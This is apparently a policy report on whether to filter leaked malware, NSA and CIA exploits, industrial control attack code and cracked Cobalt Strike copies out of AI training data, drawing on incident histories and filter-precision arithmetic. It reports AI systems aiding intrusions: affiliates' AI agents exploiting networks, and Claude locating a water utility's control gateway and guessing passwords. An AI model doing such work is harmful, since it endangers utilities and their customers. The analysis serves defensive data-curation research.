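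Within about a week of Shai-Hulud's release, the security company OX Security found a nearly unchanged clone in an npm package with 825 downloads, according to The Hacker News' *Four Malicious npm Packages Deliver Infostealers and Phantom Bot DDoS Malware* (2026). By June a variant called Miasma, whose source code had also been briefly public, was spreading through 474 compromised package releases. Clubic's *Le code source d'une des pires cyberattaques de 2026* (2026) concluded that repeating the attack no longer took expertise. Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz disagreed, telling Xakep's *Исходный код червя Miasma опубликован на GitHub* (2026) that researchers had seen no surge in attacks after the release.

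McCarthy spoke only a month after that release. Antipov (2026) reports in *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm* that a later wave infected 444 npm packages in August. But TeamPCP had been running such campaigns before it published anything, and none of these reports clearly separates TeamPCP's attacks from those of imitators.

### What the counts measure

| Leak | Early reuse | Count |
|---|---|---|
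| Zeus, May 2011 | On sale in a new kit by August | 2 kits (Sophos) |
| Mirai, September 2016 | Dyn attack three weeks later | 33 groups of control servers (Antonakakis and colleagues) |
| Babuk, September 2021 | Cheerscrypt eight months later | 10 ESXi families (SentinelOne) |
| LockBit builder, September 2022 | An intrusion almost at once | 77 samples without LockBit's name (Kaspersky) |
| VanHelsing, May 2025 | No date given | "Multiple" forks (Brandefense) |
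| Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | A clone within about a week | 474 package releases, for one variant (Xakep) |

These numbers can't be added up or ranked, because each researcher counted something different. Even counts of families can mislead. According to SecurityWeek, Fortinet established that one person wrote four of the named Mirai variants. Avast's *Hacker Creates Seven New Variants of the Mirai Botnet* found that seven more, all from a single source, differed little from the original. A shared name also doesn't prove shared code. Allender and Sirokova (2025) linked a new operation called Babuk Locker 2.0 to two groups, Skywave and Bjorka.

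Added hazard also depends on what these people would have done without the leak. Many could have bought malware or joined a gang. Zeus was sold before its source code leaked, and the gang behind Knight, another ransomware, offered its source code for sale in February 2024, according to Trend Micro's *Ransomware Spotlight*. Ransomware services also lend their programs to affiliates, who carry out the intrusions and give the service a share of the ransom. LockBit let affiliates keep up to 80%, and RansomHub, a newer service, lets them keep 90%. On a ransom of $1 million, an affiliate who switched to a leaked builder would keep an extra $100,000 to $200,000. That is a strong reason to switch, but the affiliate might have attacked the same victim without the leak.

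Intruders also have to get into a network before they can encrypt anything. Kaspersky's *Using the LockBit builder to generate targeted ransomware* describes an attacker who had an administrator's password and used the builder to make a version of the ransomware for the victim's network. The builder made the attack more efficient, but the password had already given the attacker control.

For most ransomware criminals, then, source code and builders saved labour and commission. ALPHV, Black Basta, Hive and LockBit all had ESXi programs that showed no obvious similarity to Babuk. The exceptions were people who wanted to attack but lacked a particular skill. SentinelOne concluded that Babuk's code let some groups attack Linux systems even though they might not have managed to write a working program themselves. Mirai probably did something similar for people who wanted a large botnet.

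### Copying a program and learning from it

The Shai-Hulud clone, the default LockBit samples and the attack on Dyn all involved people running a program much as they had found it. They didn't have to understand the code, because a copied file contains every line in the right order.

Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights slightly after each batch of text rather than storing the text itself, and a leaked program contributes a few of these adjustments. They mostly affect how well the model predicts similar code, such as a routine that goes through folders one by one, and much of that code also occurs in harmless programs. Models memorise some passages word for word, particularly those that occur many times in the corpus. A leak with hundreds of public copies is therefore more likely to be memorised, unless the developer removes duplicates.

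Even a well-memorised program is difficult for a model to reproduce in full. Suppose the program is 10,000 tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance of an exact copy is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%, and the average attempt contains ten errors. Some errors would be harmless, and a model that can run its own code might repair others. But a criminal who wants an exact copy can download one.

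Training on the leaked code could therefore make a model more dangerous only by improving its ability to rewrite and repair that code. Some Babuk users, for example, lacked the Linux skills for this work, but a model might supply those skills even if it had never seen Babuk, because a narrow filter keeps ordinary Linux programs.

In October 2026, the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware gangs, INC and The Gentlemen. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the servers held stolen credentials and 46 finished encryptors. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the affiliates targeted an estimated 62 organisations and used AI to exploit systems at the edge of company networks and steal data,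 with a human approving the steps. The affiliates already had plenty of encryptors, so they probably didn't mainly need help writing another, though one set of servers can't establish this for criminals in general.

An experiment could directly measure the effect of training a model on leaked malware code. A developer would train two models on the same data, except that only one would also train on the leaked code. Testers in an isolated laboratory would then give both models the same tasks, once with the leaked files available and once without.

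| | Without the files | With the files |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained without the leak | 20% of tasks solved | 60% |
| Model trained on the leak | 35% | 62% |

Training on the leak adds 15 percentage points when the files are unavailable but only two when they are available. Since the files are public, the two-point difference is the better estimate of added hazard for anyone capable of finding them. The 15-point difference would matter for beginners who don't know where to look, or if copies became scarce. A large difference with the files available, repeated across several leaks and kinds of task, would be good evidence that the model helps more than the files do.

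Moonshot's comparison of its filtered and unfiltered models can't replace this experiment, because the published scores don't distinguish attackers who have the files from those who don't. Many laboratories could afford to train two small models, although small models might memorise less than large ones and so understate the effect.

### How defenders used the leaks

The Babuk leak allowed researchers to release a free decryption tool about two months later, according to SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware*. Some of Babuk's victims could then recover files without paying. Analyzing a leaked program can also expose its mistakes. Calif, a security company, found a cryptographic error in a LockBit variant made with the leaked builder.

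Leaked code also helps defenders write signatures. Antonakakis and colleagues wrote a rule that matched text from Mirai's released source, and it identified as Mirai 141 of the 151 programs their decoy devices had collected. Signatures for whole files are more fragile, and an expert quoted by Security Boulevard doubted that they would work against altered versions of Shai-Hulud. Even an unaltered version can get through. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after a gap of 111 days, a known copy of the worm appeared in four npm releases and got past the registry's malware scanning.

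The leaks made attribution easier in some ways and harder in others. LockBit's ransomware is hard to analyse because it contains protections against reverse engineering, but its builder has none. Kaspersky learned from the builder how the ransomware stores its settings, and could then extract them from samples. Some samples contained credentials that identified the victim. *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) proposed a similar method, which sorts Mirai's descendants by the settings and password lists inside them. But before the LockBit builder leaked in September 2022, a LockBit encryptor on a victim's network was good evidence that LockBit or one of its affiliates had been there. After the leak, anyone with the builder could have put the encryptor there.

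All of this work used the files themselves and tools for taking programs apart, and none of it depended on a language model that had seen the code in training.

### Judging leaked malware by the three tests

Known leaks are among the easier targets to identify, but SentinelOne's work shows two ways a filter could lose precision. A filter that matched Babuk's encryption component would also remove legitimate software that uses the same open-source code. A filter that searched for the message SentinelOne used to find the derivatives would flag SentinelOne's own article, which quotes it.

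The leaked source code has done real harm, most clearly in the case of Mirai. The ransomware leaks mostly helped people who had other ways to get ransomware. Training a model on the leaked files probably adds little hazard, because people most often reused the code by copying it, and models are poor at copying. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, and the experiment above could overturn it, particularly for tasks such as moving a program from Windows to Linux.

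Defenders also seem likely to lose little, because a narrow filter would leave the analyses by SentinelOne, Kaspersky and others in the corpus. But developers who remove known leaks should not claim that this makes ransomware harder to obtain or use, because the present evidence does not show that it does.

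## What followed when government hacking tools leaked?

Ransomware still works after its source code leaks, because it only needs a computer that someone has already broken into. An exploit stops working once the flaw it uses is fixed, and the software's maker can fix the flaw once it is public. Intelligence agencies therefore keep their exploits secret. Between 2015 and 2017, outsiders published three large collections of government hacking tools.

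### Three collections

Hacking Team was a company in Milan that sold intrusion and surveillance software to governments and police forces. In July 2015 a hacktivist known as Phineas Fisher published its emails, contracts and source code. The files contained exploits for flaws unknown to Adobe in its Flash software, then a common browser add-on. Adobe issued fixes within days, but criminals had already added at least one of the exploits to kits that infect the computers of people visiting websites. There is no reliable count of the victims.

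The second collection belonged to the Equation Group, the security industry's name for a team that researchers believe is part of the US National Security Agency (NSA). A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the tools up for auction in August 2016 and then released them in batches. The most damaging batch, a large set of tools for attacking Microsoft products, came out on 14 April 2017, according to CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017). It included an exploit called EternalBlue and a backdoor called DoublePulsar, which gives an intruder a hidden way into a machine.

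WikiLeaks published the third collection, which came from the CIA, starting with Vault 7 on 7 March 2017. The Vault 7 releases were mostly documents from 2013 to 2016 about compromising phones, browsers, smart TVs and cars. Vault 8 followed in November with source code for Hive, the CIA's software for controlling its implants on other people's computers. Hive is unrelated to the ransomware gang of the same name. In 2023 the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 described a backdoor adapted from the Hive code. No known outbreak from the CIA material compares with the two that followed the NSA leak.

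### EternalBlue from patch to worm

EternalBlue attacks the part of Windows that shares files over a network. Microsoft's patch notice, *MS17-010* (2017), warns that an attacker could run code on a machine by sending it specially crafted messages. Because nobody has to open an attachment, the flaw is well suited to a worm.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft patches supported versions of Windows | 0 |
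| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads, and Microsoft releases the fix for Windows XP and other old versions | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya spreads | 105 |

Most of the leaked exploits were already out of date. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) lists twelve by code name. Nine used flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. The March patch fixed four of these, and the other five had been fixed years before. The remaining three exploits didn't work on Windows 7 or later.

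WannaCry, a ransomware worm, reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into its effects on the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, which run hospitals and similar services. WannaCry locked staff at 34 trusts out of devices, and the other 46 reported disruption without infection, some because they had shut down their systems as a precaution. It also infected 595 general practices. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the full number was above 19,000. The damage would have been worse if a researcher had not triggered a kill switch on the evening of the attack, which stopped WannaCry from locking more devices.

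Estimates of the cost are much less precise than these counts. The health department did not know what the disruption cost the NHS. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) puts the worldwide damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts it in the billions.

A patch existed for most of the NHS machines that WannaCry infected. The majority ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and a minority ran Windows XP. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent critical alerts about the patch in March and April. It had also assessed security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Organisations could have protected even unpatched machines by managing their internet firewalls properly.

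Microsoft, however, no longer supported Windows XP for ordinary customers. It released the fix for such old systems to everyone on the day of the attack, four weeks after the exploit became public. Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) calls this step "highly unusual."

### What NotPetya cost

NotPetya spread from the servers of a Ukrainian software company to large businesses around the world. It looked like ransomware, but its purpose was destruction. Fortune (2018) reports that the British and American governments officially blamed Russia, which had denied responsibility, in February 2018.

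NotPetya used EternalBlue, but it also carried Mimikatz, a program that recovers passwords from a computer's memory. Smarter MSP notes that the stolen passwords put even patched machines at risk. A company could install the March update on 990 of its 1,000 computers and still lose most of them if one of the other ten held an administrator's password. Some of NotPetya's harm would therefore probably have happened without the leaked exploit.

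The usual estimate of the damage is more than $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired (quoted in Xanni, 2018). Companies' own reported losses add up to much less. The six largest on a list available through Zinio total about $2.3 billion, led by the drug company Merck with $870 million. The Irregular Warfare Initiative counts $4.9 billion in publicly reported losses and assumes that victims who published no figure lost little.

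Even the figures for single companies vary. FedEx's loss through its subsidiary TNT Express is $300 million according to the Council on Foreign Relations, $400 million on the list and $1 billion in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's total. Part of the difference is probably because companies raised their early estimates as repairs went on.

The assumption about silent victims is doubtful. Small firms don't have to tell investors what an attack cost them, and a company's accounts leave out its customers' losses. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) found that the disruption spread from the firms NotPetya hit to their customers, which amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. The true total could well be near the White House's figure, but nobody has shown how the White House reached it. None of these totals separates the damage from EternalBlue from the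 damage from stolen passwords.

### Groups that had the tools before the leak

At least two espionage groups were using Equation Group tools, or close copies of them, before the Shadow Brokers published anything.

Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that on 31 March 2016 a group that Symantec calls Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with a variant of the DoublePulsar backdoor. An hour later it attacked a school or university in Belgium. Buckeye installed the backdoor with its own exploit tool, which combined two flaws then unknown to Microsoft. Its variant had code for newer versions of Windows than the leaked one, and the group never used the framework that the Equation Group had built to manage its tools. Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tools from traces in network traffic, perhaps after watching an Equation Group attack. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions,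 is more cautious. It says the group "may have used" such a tool and that nobody knows how the group got it.

The evidence in the second case is stronger. Microsoft had attributed Jian, an exploit that gives an intruder already inside a Windows machine full control of it, to the Chinese group APT31. Itkin and Cohen found that Jian was a copy of an Equation Group exploit code-named EpMe, and that APT31 must have had the files themselves. The working part of Jian dates from October 2014, more than two years before the leak. Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014*, accepts this order of events, with the one caveat that the groups' links to their governments are probable rather than proven.

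So publication can't be the only cause of the harm these tools did when others used them, but it seems to have caused most of it. Symantec believes Buckeye wanted to steal information, and describes attacks on a handful of targets. The worms came after April 2017, when anyone could download the exploit.

### Known files and unknown copies

The original files are easy to identify because they have a known release date and distinctive names, and the Equation Group used regular abbreviations, such as ETBL for EternalBlue. A developer with a copy of the archive could match its scripts and settings files exactly. The Vault documents are also fixed sets with known contents.

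EternalBlue leaked as a compiled program, which a text corpus would seldom contain. A corpus is more likely to contain versions that other people rewrote. Within weeks, penetration testers had rewritten the exploit in ordinary scripting languages, and people writing tutorials and tools for penetration testing have copied and altered those versions since. These versions share few exact lines with the leaked files, and some don't mention the exploit's name.

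Suppose that 1,000 documents in a corpus mention EternalBlue. Ten are copies of leaked scripts, 40 contain working rewrites, and 950 are advisories, news and analysis. If the goal is to remove the scripts and rewrites, a filter that matches known files has a precision of 100% but a recall of only 20% (10 / 50). A filter that removes every document containing the name has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5% (50 / 1,000). The second filter would delete Microsoft's list of the leaked exploits, which includes twelve code names and the information customers needed to protect themselves.

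Much of Hacking Team's leaked archive is business correspondence, which journalists and human rights groups used as evidence that the company had sold spyware to repressive governments. A filter that matched the whole archive would remove that evidence along with the spyware's source code.

### What defenders learned from the files

Publishing the NSA's tools led directly to some fixes. Itkin and Cohen describe a second Equation Group exploit, EpMo, whose flaw Microsoft fixed in May 2017, apparently because of the leak, without giving it a CVE. In June, Microsoft released further updates and added their CVE numbers to its list of the leaked exploits. Cisco found a serious flaw in its network switches by reading the Vault 7 documents.

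The leaked files also gave analysts something to compare other attacks with. Itkin and Cohen wrote signatures for an unusual table of settings inside Jian, a supposedly Chinese exploit, and searched a collection of samples for it. They found two files from the Shadow Brokers' release, which showed that Jian was American in origin. Without the leak, the search would probably have found nothing to explain the table. Check Point Research's *A Deep Dive into DoubleFeature, Equation Group’s Post-Exploitation Dashboard* (2021) analysed another component of the leaked framework more than four years after the leak.

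As with the ransomware leaks, the analysts needed the files themselves, and a model could learn the code names from their published work.

### How a leaked arsenal ages

TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft patches most NSA Windows exploits* dates the fixes for the leaked exploits from October 2008 to March 2017. The newest fix is now more than nine years old, and every version of Windows released since then came without the flaws. The exploits still work on machines that nobody has updated or replaced, which are most likely to be in places such as hospitals and factories.

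The decline was slow at first. Between 15 May and mid-September 2017, NHS bodies identified 92 more organisations whose systems had contacted WannaCry's kill-switch address, though some were probably doing security work. Someone was still using Buckeye's tools in September 2018, and the latest sample Symantec found dates from March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the second of the two flaws.

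Present-day use is harder to measure. The US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities includes the flaw behind EternalBlue, but an entry there means only that attackers have used a flaw at some time. Counts of attempted attacks can mislead too, because an infected machine may keep trying to spread the worm for years, even to computers that aren't vulnerable. The number of successful intrusions per year that relied on these flaws would be a better measure, but many would happen inside private networks, where outsiders can't count them.

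Software for controlling compromised machines doesn't depend on a particular flaw, so it can remain useful after flaws are patched. The backdoor based on Hive appeared more than five years after WikiLeaks published the code.

Leaked hacking tools are most dangerous just after they leak, when a model's training data is unlikely to add much to the danger. WannaCry came 28 days after the Shadow Brokers' release. Beam's pretraining and reinforcement learning took about seven weeks, so a similar run started on the day of the leak would have finished in early June, three weeks after WannaCry. A model that can search the web could read the leaked files on the first day, and a filter on its training data would not prevent that.

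By the time a model has learned from a leak, the exploits have usually lost much of their value, and the files and rewritten versions are freely available. The added risk is probably very small for EternalBlue and somewhat larger for control software, which a model might help to adapt. Removing exact copies of the leaked code would barely affect defenders and is worth doing if a developer is already matching known files. Filtering out the rewritten versions would be a mistake, because it would take tutorials and test tools away from the people who check whether a hospital has installed the March 2017 patch, while barely hindering attackers.

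## Does attack code for industrial control systems make a good target?

Unlike EternalBlue, which needed an unpatched flaw, an attack on industrial machinery may not need any flaw, because much of the equipment carries out any correctly written command that reaches it. According to Vedere Labs' *Industroyer2 and INCONTROLLER*, attackers still prefer to abuse the equipment's own functions.

An industrial control system consists of the computers and devices that run a physical process. In a water treatment plant, for example, a sensor measures the chlorine in the water. A controller, which is a small, rugged computer, compares the reading with a target and adjusts a pump. Operators follow the process on a screen and can change the target. The devices exchange readings and commands in a shared format called a protocol. Nearly every industry now uses Modbus, one of the oldest protocols, which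 dates from 1979.

### What an attacker has to know about a plant

The same ransomware can lock the files of a bank or a dental clinic, but someone who wants to damage a plant has to know which change would do harm there and whether the plant's protections would prevent it. In 2026 an intruder at an Israeli food producer altered valve settings in the refrigeration system. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) says that sending such commands has been easy for years. The intruder also knew enough refrigeration engineering to tell what the compressors would not survive, which is a rarer skill.

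Attackers can learn from the victim how a control system behaves. The industrial security company Dragos found that several state-aligned groups spent 2025 working this out, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026). They copied configuration and alarm files from engineers' computers. LeMagIT's *L’évolution des menaces dans l’environnement industriel en 2025* reports that one group, Voltzite, was investigating what would make a process shut down.

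### The known families

Dragos classes a program as industrial malware if it can work with industrial devices or protocols, its makers designed it to do harm, and it can do that harm (Wylie, 2025, *Understanding ICS Malware*). Only nine families had met this definition by June 2025. Six are in the table, and the others are Havex, BlackEnergy2 and Fuxnet.

| Family | Target | Outcome | Public material |
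|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (found in 2010) | Uranium centrifuges in Iran | Destroyed centrifuges, by most accounts | Compiled copies and analyses |
| Industroyer (2016) | Ukraine's power grid | A power cut | Compiled copies and analyses |
| Triton (2017) | Safety system at a Saudi oil and gas site | Several shutdowns | Analyses with excerpts of reconstructed code |
| Industroyer2 (2022) | Circuit breakers in Ukraine | No confirmed power cut | A detailed analysis |
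| Pipedream, or Incontroller (2022) | Controllers from Schneider Electric and Omron, and servers that use the OPC UA protocol | No known attack | A government advisory and a detailed analysis |
| FrostyGoop (2024) | Heating controllers in Lviv, Ukraine | Loss of heating for up to two days | Compiled samples and settings files |

The source code for these attacks does not seem to have leaked, unlike that of Zeus and Babuk. Most of what the public has is compiled programs rather than text. Triton is an exception because part of it was compiled Python, which people can usually turn back into readable code easily.

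Triton attacked safety controllers, the devices that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. It gave the attackers access to a controller even when its physical key was set to block changes. Wylie notes that the attackers could have shut the plant down with much simpler commands, which suggests that they wanted something more specific than a shutdown. But Triton's reach was narrow. Its code contained memory addresses from one product's software, and investigators know of only one victim.

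Pipedream covers more kinds of equipment. CISA's *APT Cyber Tools Targeting ICS/SCADA Devices*, a joint advisory from American agencies, warned that the tools could find, compromise and control the devices once the attackers had access to the network. The OPC Foundation, which maintains the OPC UA protocol, disputed part of this in *CISA Alert (AA22-103A)* (2022), saying that the tools did not compromise OPC UA servers and used the protocol as intended, with passwords the attackers had obtained elsewhere.

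FrostyGoop was even simpler. It could send three standard Modbus commands, one to read a controller's values and two to change them, according to *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024). Its makers took the Modbus code from a public library. In January 2024 attackers sent Modbus commands to heating controllers in Lviv, which then reported false measurements. Dragos believes the attackers used FrostyGoop. They may have entered the network nine months earlier.

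Accounts of the damage differ. Graham and colleagues write that the company supplied more than 600 apartment buildings and that repairs took almost two days in sub-zero weather. Ukraine's security service told The Record that more than 600 households lost heating and hot water and that the company restored service quickly. Dragos got its details from a branch of the same service, so the difference is hard to explain.

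### Finds from 2025 and 2026

In April 2026 SentinelOne described fast16, malware from 2005 that predates Stuxnet. The Hacker News (2026) reports that fast16 altered the results of high-precision calculations. Some of its rules took effect only in simulations relevant to nuclear weapons. Fast16 did not act on machinery, so it probably falls outside Dragos's definition, even though its makers needed expert knowledge of weapons physics.

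ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, had the opposite problem. The security company Darktrace thought a working version could have caused real damage by raising chlorine levels. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* rejects this assessment. The code looked for programs and files that don't exist, which Dragos thinks a language model guessed. Fixing one error would leave many others, and a working attack would need months of research on desalination and on the victim. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* independently concludes that the program is probably a mock-up, which makes Darktrace's warning hard to defend.

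Attacks on infrastructure in this period mostly used methods other than industrial malware. In December 2025 attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). They tampered with devices' built-in software and tried to erase data with a program called DynoWiper. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* reports that electricity and heat kept flowing. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) describes a March 2026 attack in which ordinary ransomware reached the control computers of a water plant in Minot, North Dakota, and staff worked by hand for about 16 hours. A filter for industrial malware would miss the programs used in attacks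 like these.

### Does severity excuse a less accurate filter?

The argument for filtering out this code is that few specimens exist, the consequences of its use can be severe, and hardly anyone needs it. Most people who study it work for specialised companies that already have samples. Pahl and Wylie, in *What is ICS Malware & How We Detect It*, describe detection as noticing departures from a site's normal behaviour, which depends more on knowing the protocols and the site than on having a copy of the malware.

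Severity might also justify deleting more harmless documents by mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged document really is attack code, *H* the harm from training on such a document, and *L* the loss from removing a legitimate one. Removal is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (H + L).

If keeping a piece of attack code does as much harm as removing a harmless document, more than half of the documents the filter removes must be attack code. If it does 99 times as much harm, one in a hundred is enough. A developer worried about attacks that cut off power in winter might therefore accept a very imprecise filter.

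But *H* is the added hazard, which is the damage an attack would do multiplied by how much training on the code raises the chance of that attack. Suppose an attack on a power grid does 1,000 times as much damage as a typical ransomware attack. If training on grid malware raises the chance of a grid attack by one ten-thousandth as much as training on ransomware raises the chance of a ransomware attack, *H* for grid malware is a tenth of *H* for ransomware. The most damaging attacks also require the most expertise and preparation, so training on old code may well make them only slightly more likely.

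Each mistaken deletion also does more harm as deletions add up, because the field is small. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents has 200,000 about industrial control, 500 of which contain attack code. A filter that flags 50,000 of the 200,000 and catches all 500 has a precision of 1%. It deletes 49,500 legitimate documents, which is a tiny share of the corpus but about a quarter of its legitimate material on industrial control. Other documents may make up for the first few thousand deletions, but later deletions could remove the only explanation of a particular controller's settings.

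### The same manuals run the plants

The people who would bear this loss have few other sources of help. Kaspersky ICS CERT describes water and other utilities as typically small private companies with modest budgets. John Watters, who runs a security company, said in SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* that a water utility with 900 employees might have one IT worker responsible for everything from email to the controllers. Watters has services to sell, but Dragos estimates reported by LeMagIT also suggest a shortage of help. Fewer than 10% of industrial networks have monitoring, by those estimates, and a quarter of advisories on industrial flaws offer neither a fix nor a way to reduce the risk. In those cases operators have to work out a protection from knowledge of the equipment, and a general-purpose model may be the closest thing they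 have to an expert.

Attackers and legitimate engineers use some of the same code. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* describes a US advisory of 19 August 2026 about attacks on Siemens controllers. The attackers combined AI-written scripts with open-source automation libraries to make tools that looked like ordinary monitoring software. Removing those libraries from training data would hinder such attackers only a little, because they could still download the libraries. It would also make a model worse at writing genuine monitoring software.

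An intrusion in Mexico gives some indication of which knowledge in a model helps an attacker. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how someone broke into the office network of a water utility serving Monterrey in January 2026, using AI models for much of the technical work. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial systems, but Anthropic's model Claude found a server linking the office network to the control system, identified it as important, and studied the manufacturer's documentation. It then tried lists of likely passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further.

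Claude could have learned what an industrial gateway is from product literature and ordinary engineering texts. A narrow filter would keep both, so it probably would not have changed what happened in Monterrey. Dragos concluded that current models add no new industrial attack capabilities but make industrial systems more visible to intruders. The agencies behind the August advisory were more worried, saying that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop exploits for these controllers, according to Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026). But this effect comes from general programming ability and public information about the devices, and neither depends on training with Stuxnet or Triton.

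The need for knowledge of a particular site also limits what an AI model could do with old malware, though less for some families than for others. Triton suited one model of safety controller. FrostyGoop could change values on many kinds of device that use Modbus, and Graham and colleagues count more than 46,000 Modbus devices reachable from the internet. An attacker would still need site knowledge to tell which values matter, but a careless one could cause trouble by changing values at random, using commands in the public specification.

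### Which documents to remove

| Document | Decision |
|---|---|
| Code of known families, including versions reconstructed from compiled programs | Remove |
| Protocol specifications, automation libraries and equipment manuals | Keep |
| Government advisories and malware analyses | Keep, including short excerpts of code |
| Test tools and collections of exploits for industrial devices | Doubtful |

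In 2023, Dragos found a program that was hard to classify, which it calls IoT Exploit Tool. The program contained about 175 exploits for industrial products and partly supported 19 industrial protocols. All the industrial exploits Dragos analysed were for publicly known flaws. The program could clearly do harm, but it also had careful documentation and could detect some malware. Dragos traced it to a likely developer but could not establish malicious intent, and concluded that it was probably a tool for security testers.

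Wylie treats such decisions as intelligence work, in which analysts weigh evidence about victims, developers and known groups. A training filter usually has only the text, from which it can recognise industrial protocols and perhaps harmful functions, but often not the author's intent. A model would learn the same things from the code whoever wrote it, but intent matters for defenders, since a small utility company may depend on testers who use such tools.

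Many scripts in IoT Exploit Tool are labelled as non-destructive checks, which look for a flaw without damaging the device. A developer could keep such scripts in the training data and remove ones that stop or reprogram equipment, at least where the scripts are labelled.

A filter that deleted every document containing attack code would also delete Wylie's paper, which reproduces a researcher's exploit for a Schneider Electric flaw and a reconstructed excerpt of Triton.

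With only nine families of attack code, a developer has little material for training a classifier, but can match known code against a list. Filtering by that list would take almost nothing away from defenders and would probably reduce the hazard very little. A broader filter on industrial attack methods would remove some of the knowledge that helped in Monterrey, but plant operators would lose that knowledge too.

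If source code for something like Pipedream leaked, the case for filtering would be stronger. Its tools work with equipment from several manufacturers, so a model that had learned to adapt them could help attackers target many sites. Controllers often stay in service for decades, so such code would probably remain dangerous much longer than EternalBlue did.

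## Should pirated intrusion frameworks and detection-evading tools be filtered?

Cobalt Strike, unlike Triton and FrostyGoop, has lawful buyers. The software company Fortra sells it to penetration testers, who need the network owner's permission to use it. However, the UK's National Crime Agency says that pirated copies have a reputation as the "go-to" intrusion tool for criminals.

### What testers pay for

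A command-and-control framework lets someone who has got into a network direct many compromised computers from a single screen. Each computer runs a small program, the agent, which contacts a server that the intruder controls, collects instructions and sends back the results. Cobalt Strike's agent is called Beacon (The Hacker News, 2022). SecurityWeek's *Google Making Cobalt Strike Pentesting Tool Harder to Abuse* describes the whole product as a point-and-click system.

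Suppose the company that sells the dental booking software wants to know whether its staff would notice an intruder. It hires a tester, who installs an agent on one employee's laptop and spends three weeks working quietly towards the patient database. She then compares her log with the alerts the security staff received and shows them which steps they missed, which they wouldn't learn from finding another flaw in the program. Fortra's *Adversary Simulation and Red Team Operations* describes Cobalt Strike similarly, as a way to imitate a quiet intruder who has been in a network for a long time. A new licence cost $3,500 per user for a year in 2022, according to ThreatDown's *Google publishes Yara rules for Cobalt Strike*. Writing and maintaining an equivalent would probably cost a tester far more.

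### Cracked copies and the campaign against them

Fortra vets its Cobalt Strike customers, so criminals take older versions and crack them to run without a valid licence. Greg Sinclair, a security engineer at Google, said these cracked copies are "just as powerful" as the retail ones but hard to upgrade, according to Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers*. His team found 34 cracked releases, the oldest from 2012.

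Attackers used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike against the government of Costa Rica and Ireland's public health service, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023). In the 2021 Irish attack, they took over more than 80% of the service's computer systems. Microsoft linked the ransomware families deployed with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Microsoft also saw groups acting for the Russian, Chinese, Vietnamese and Iranian governments use them.

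On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, which healthcare bodies use to share information about threats, to disrupt the servers behind the cracked copies and then ask internet providers to take them offline. Part of their case was a copyright claim, since the copies contained altered Microsoft and Fortra code. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, told Pallardy in *Microsoft Teams Up to Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals* that the action would strain criminals' resources but not stop them.

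Police joined in on a larger scale in June 2024. During one week of Operation Morpheus, led by the National Crime Agency, investigators flagged 690 internet addresses in 27 countries to the companies hosting them. By the end of the week, 593 of them (86%) were offline.

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. It added that the average time between finding a copy and removing it was now under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. Fortra did not explain how it counted the copies, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Other companies count all the Cobalt Strike servers they can find, including those of lawful testers, so their figures cannot be used to check the 80% claim.

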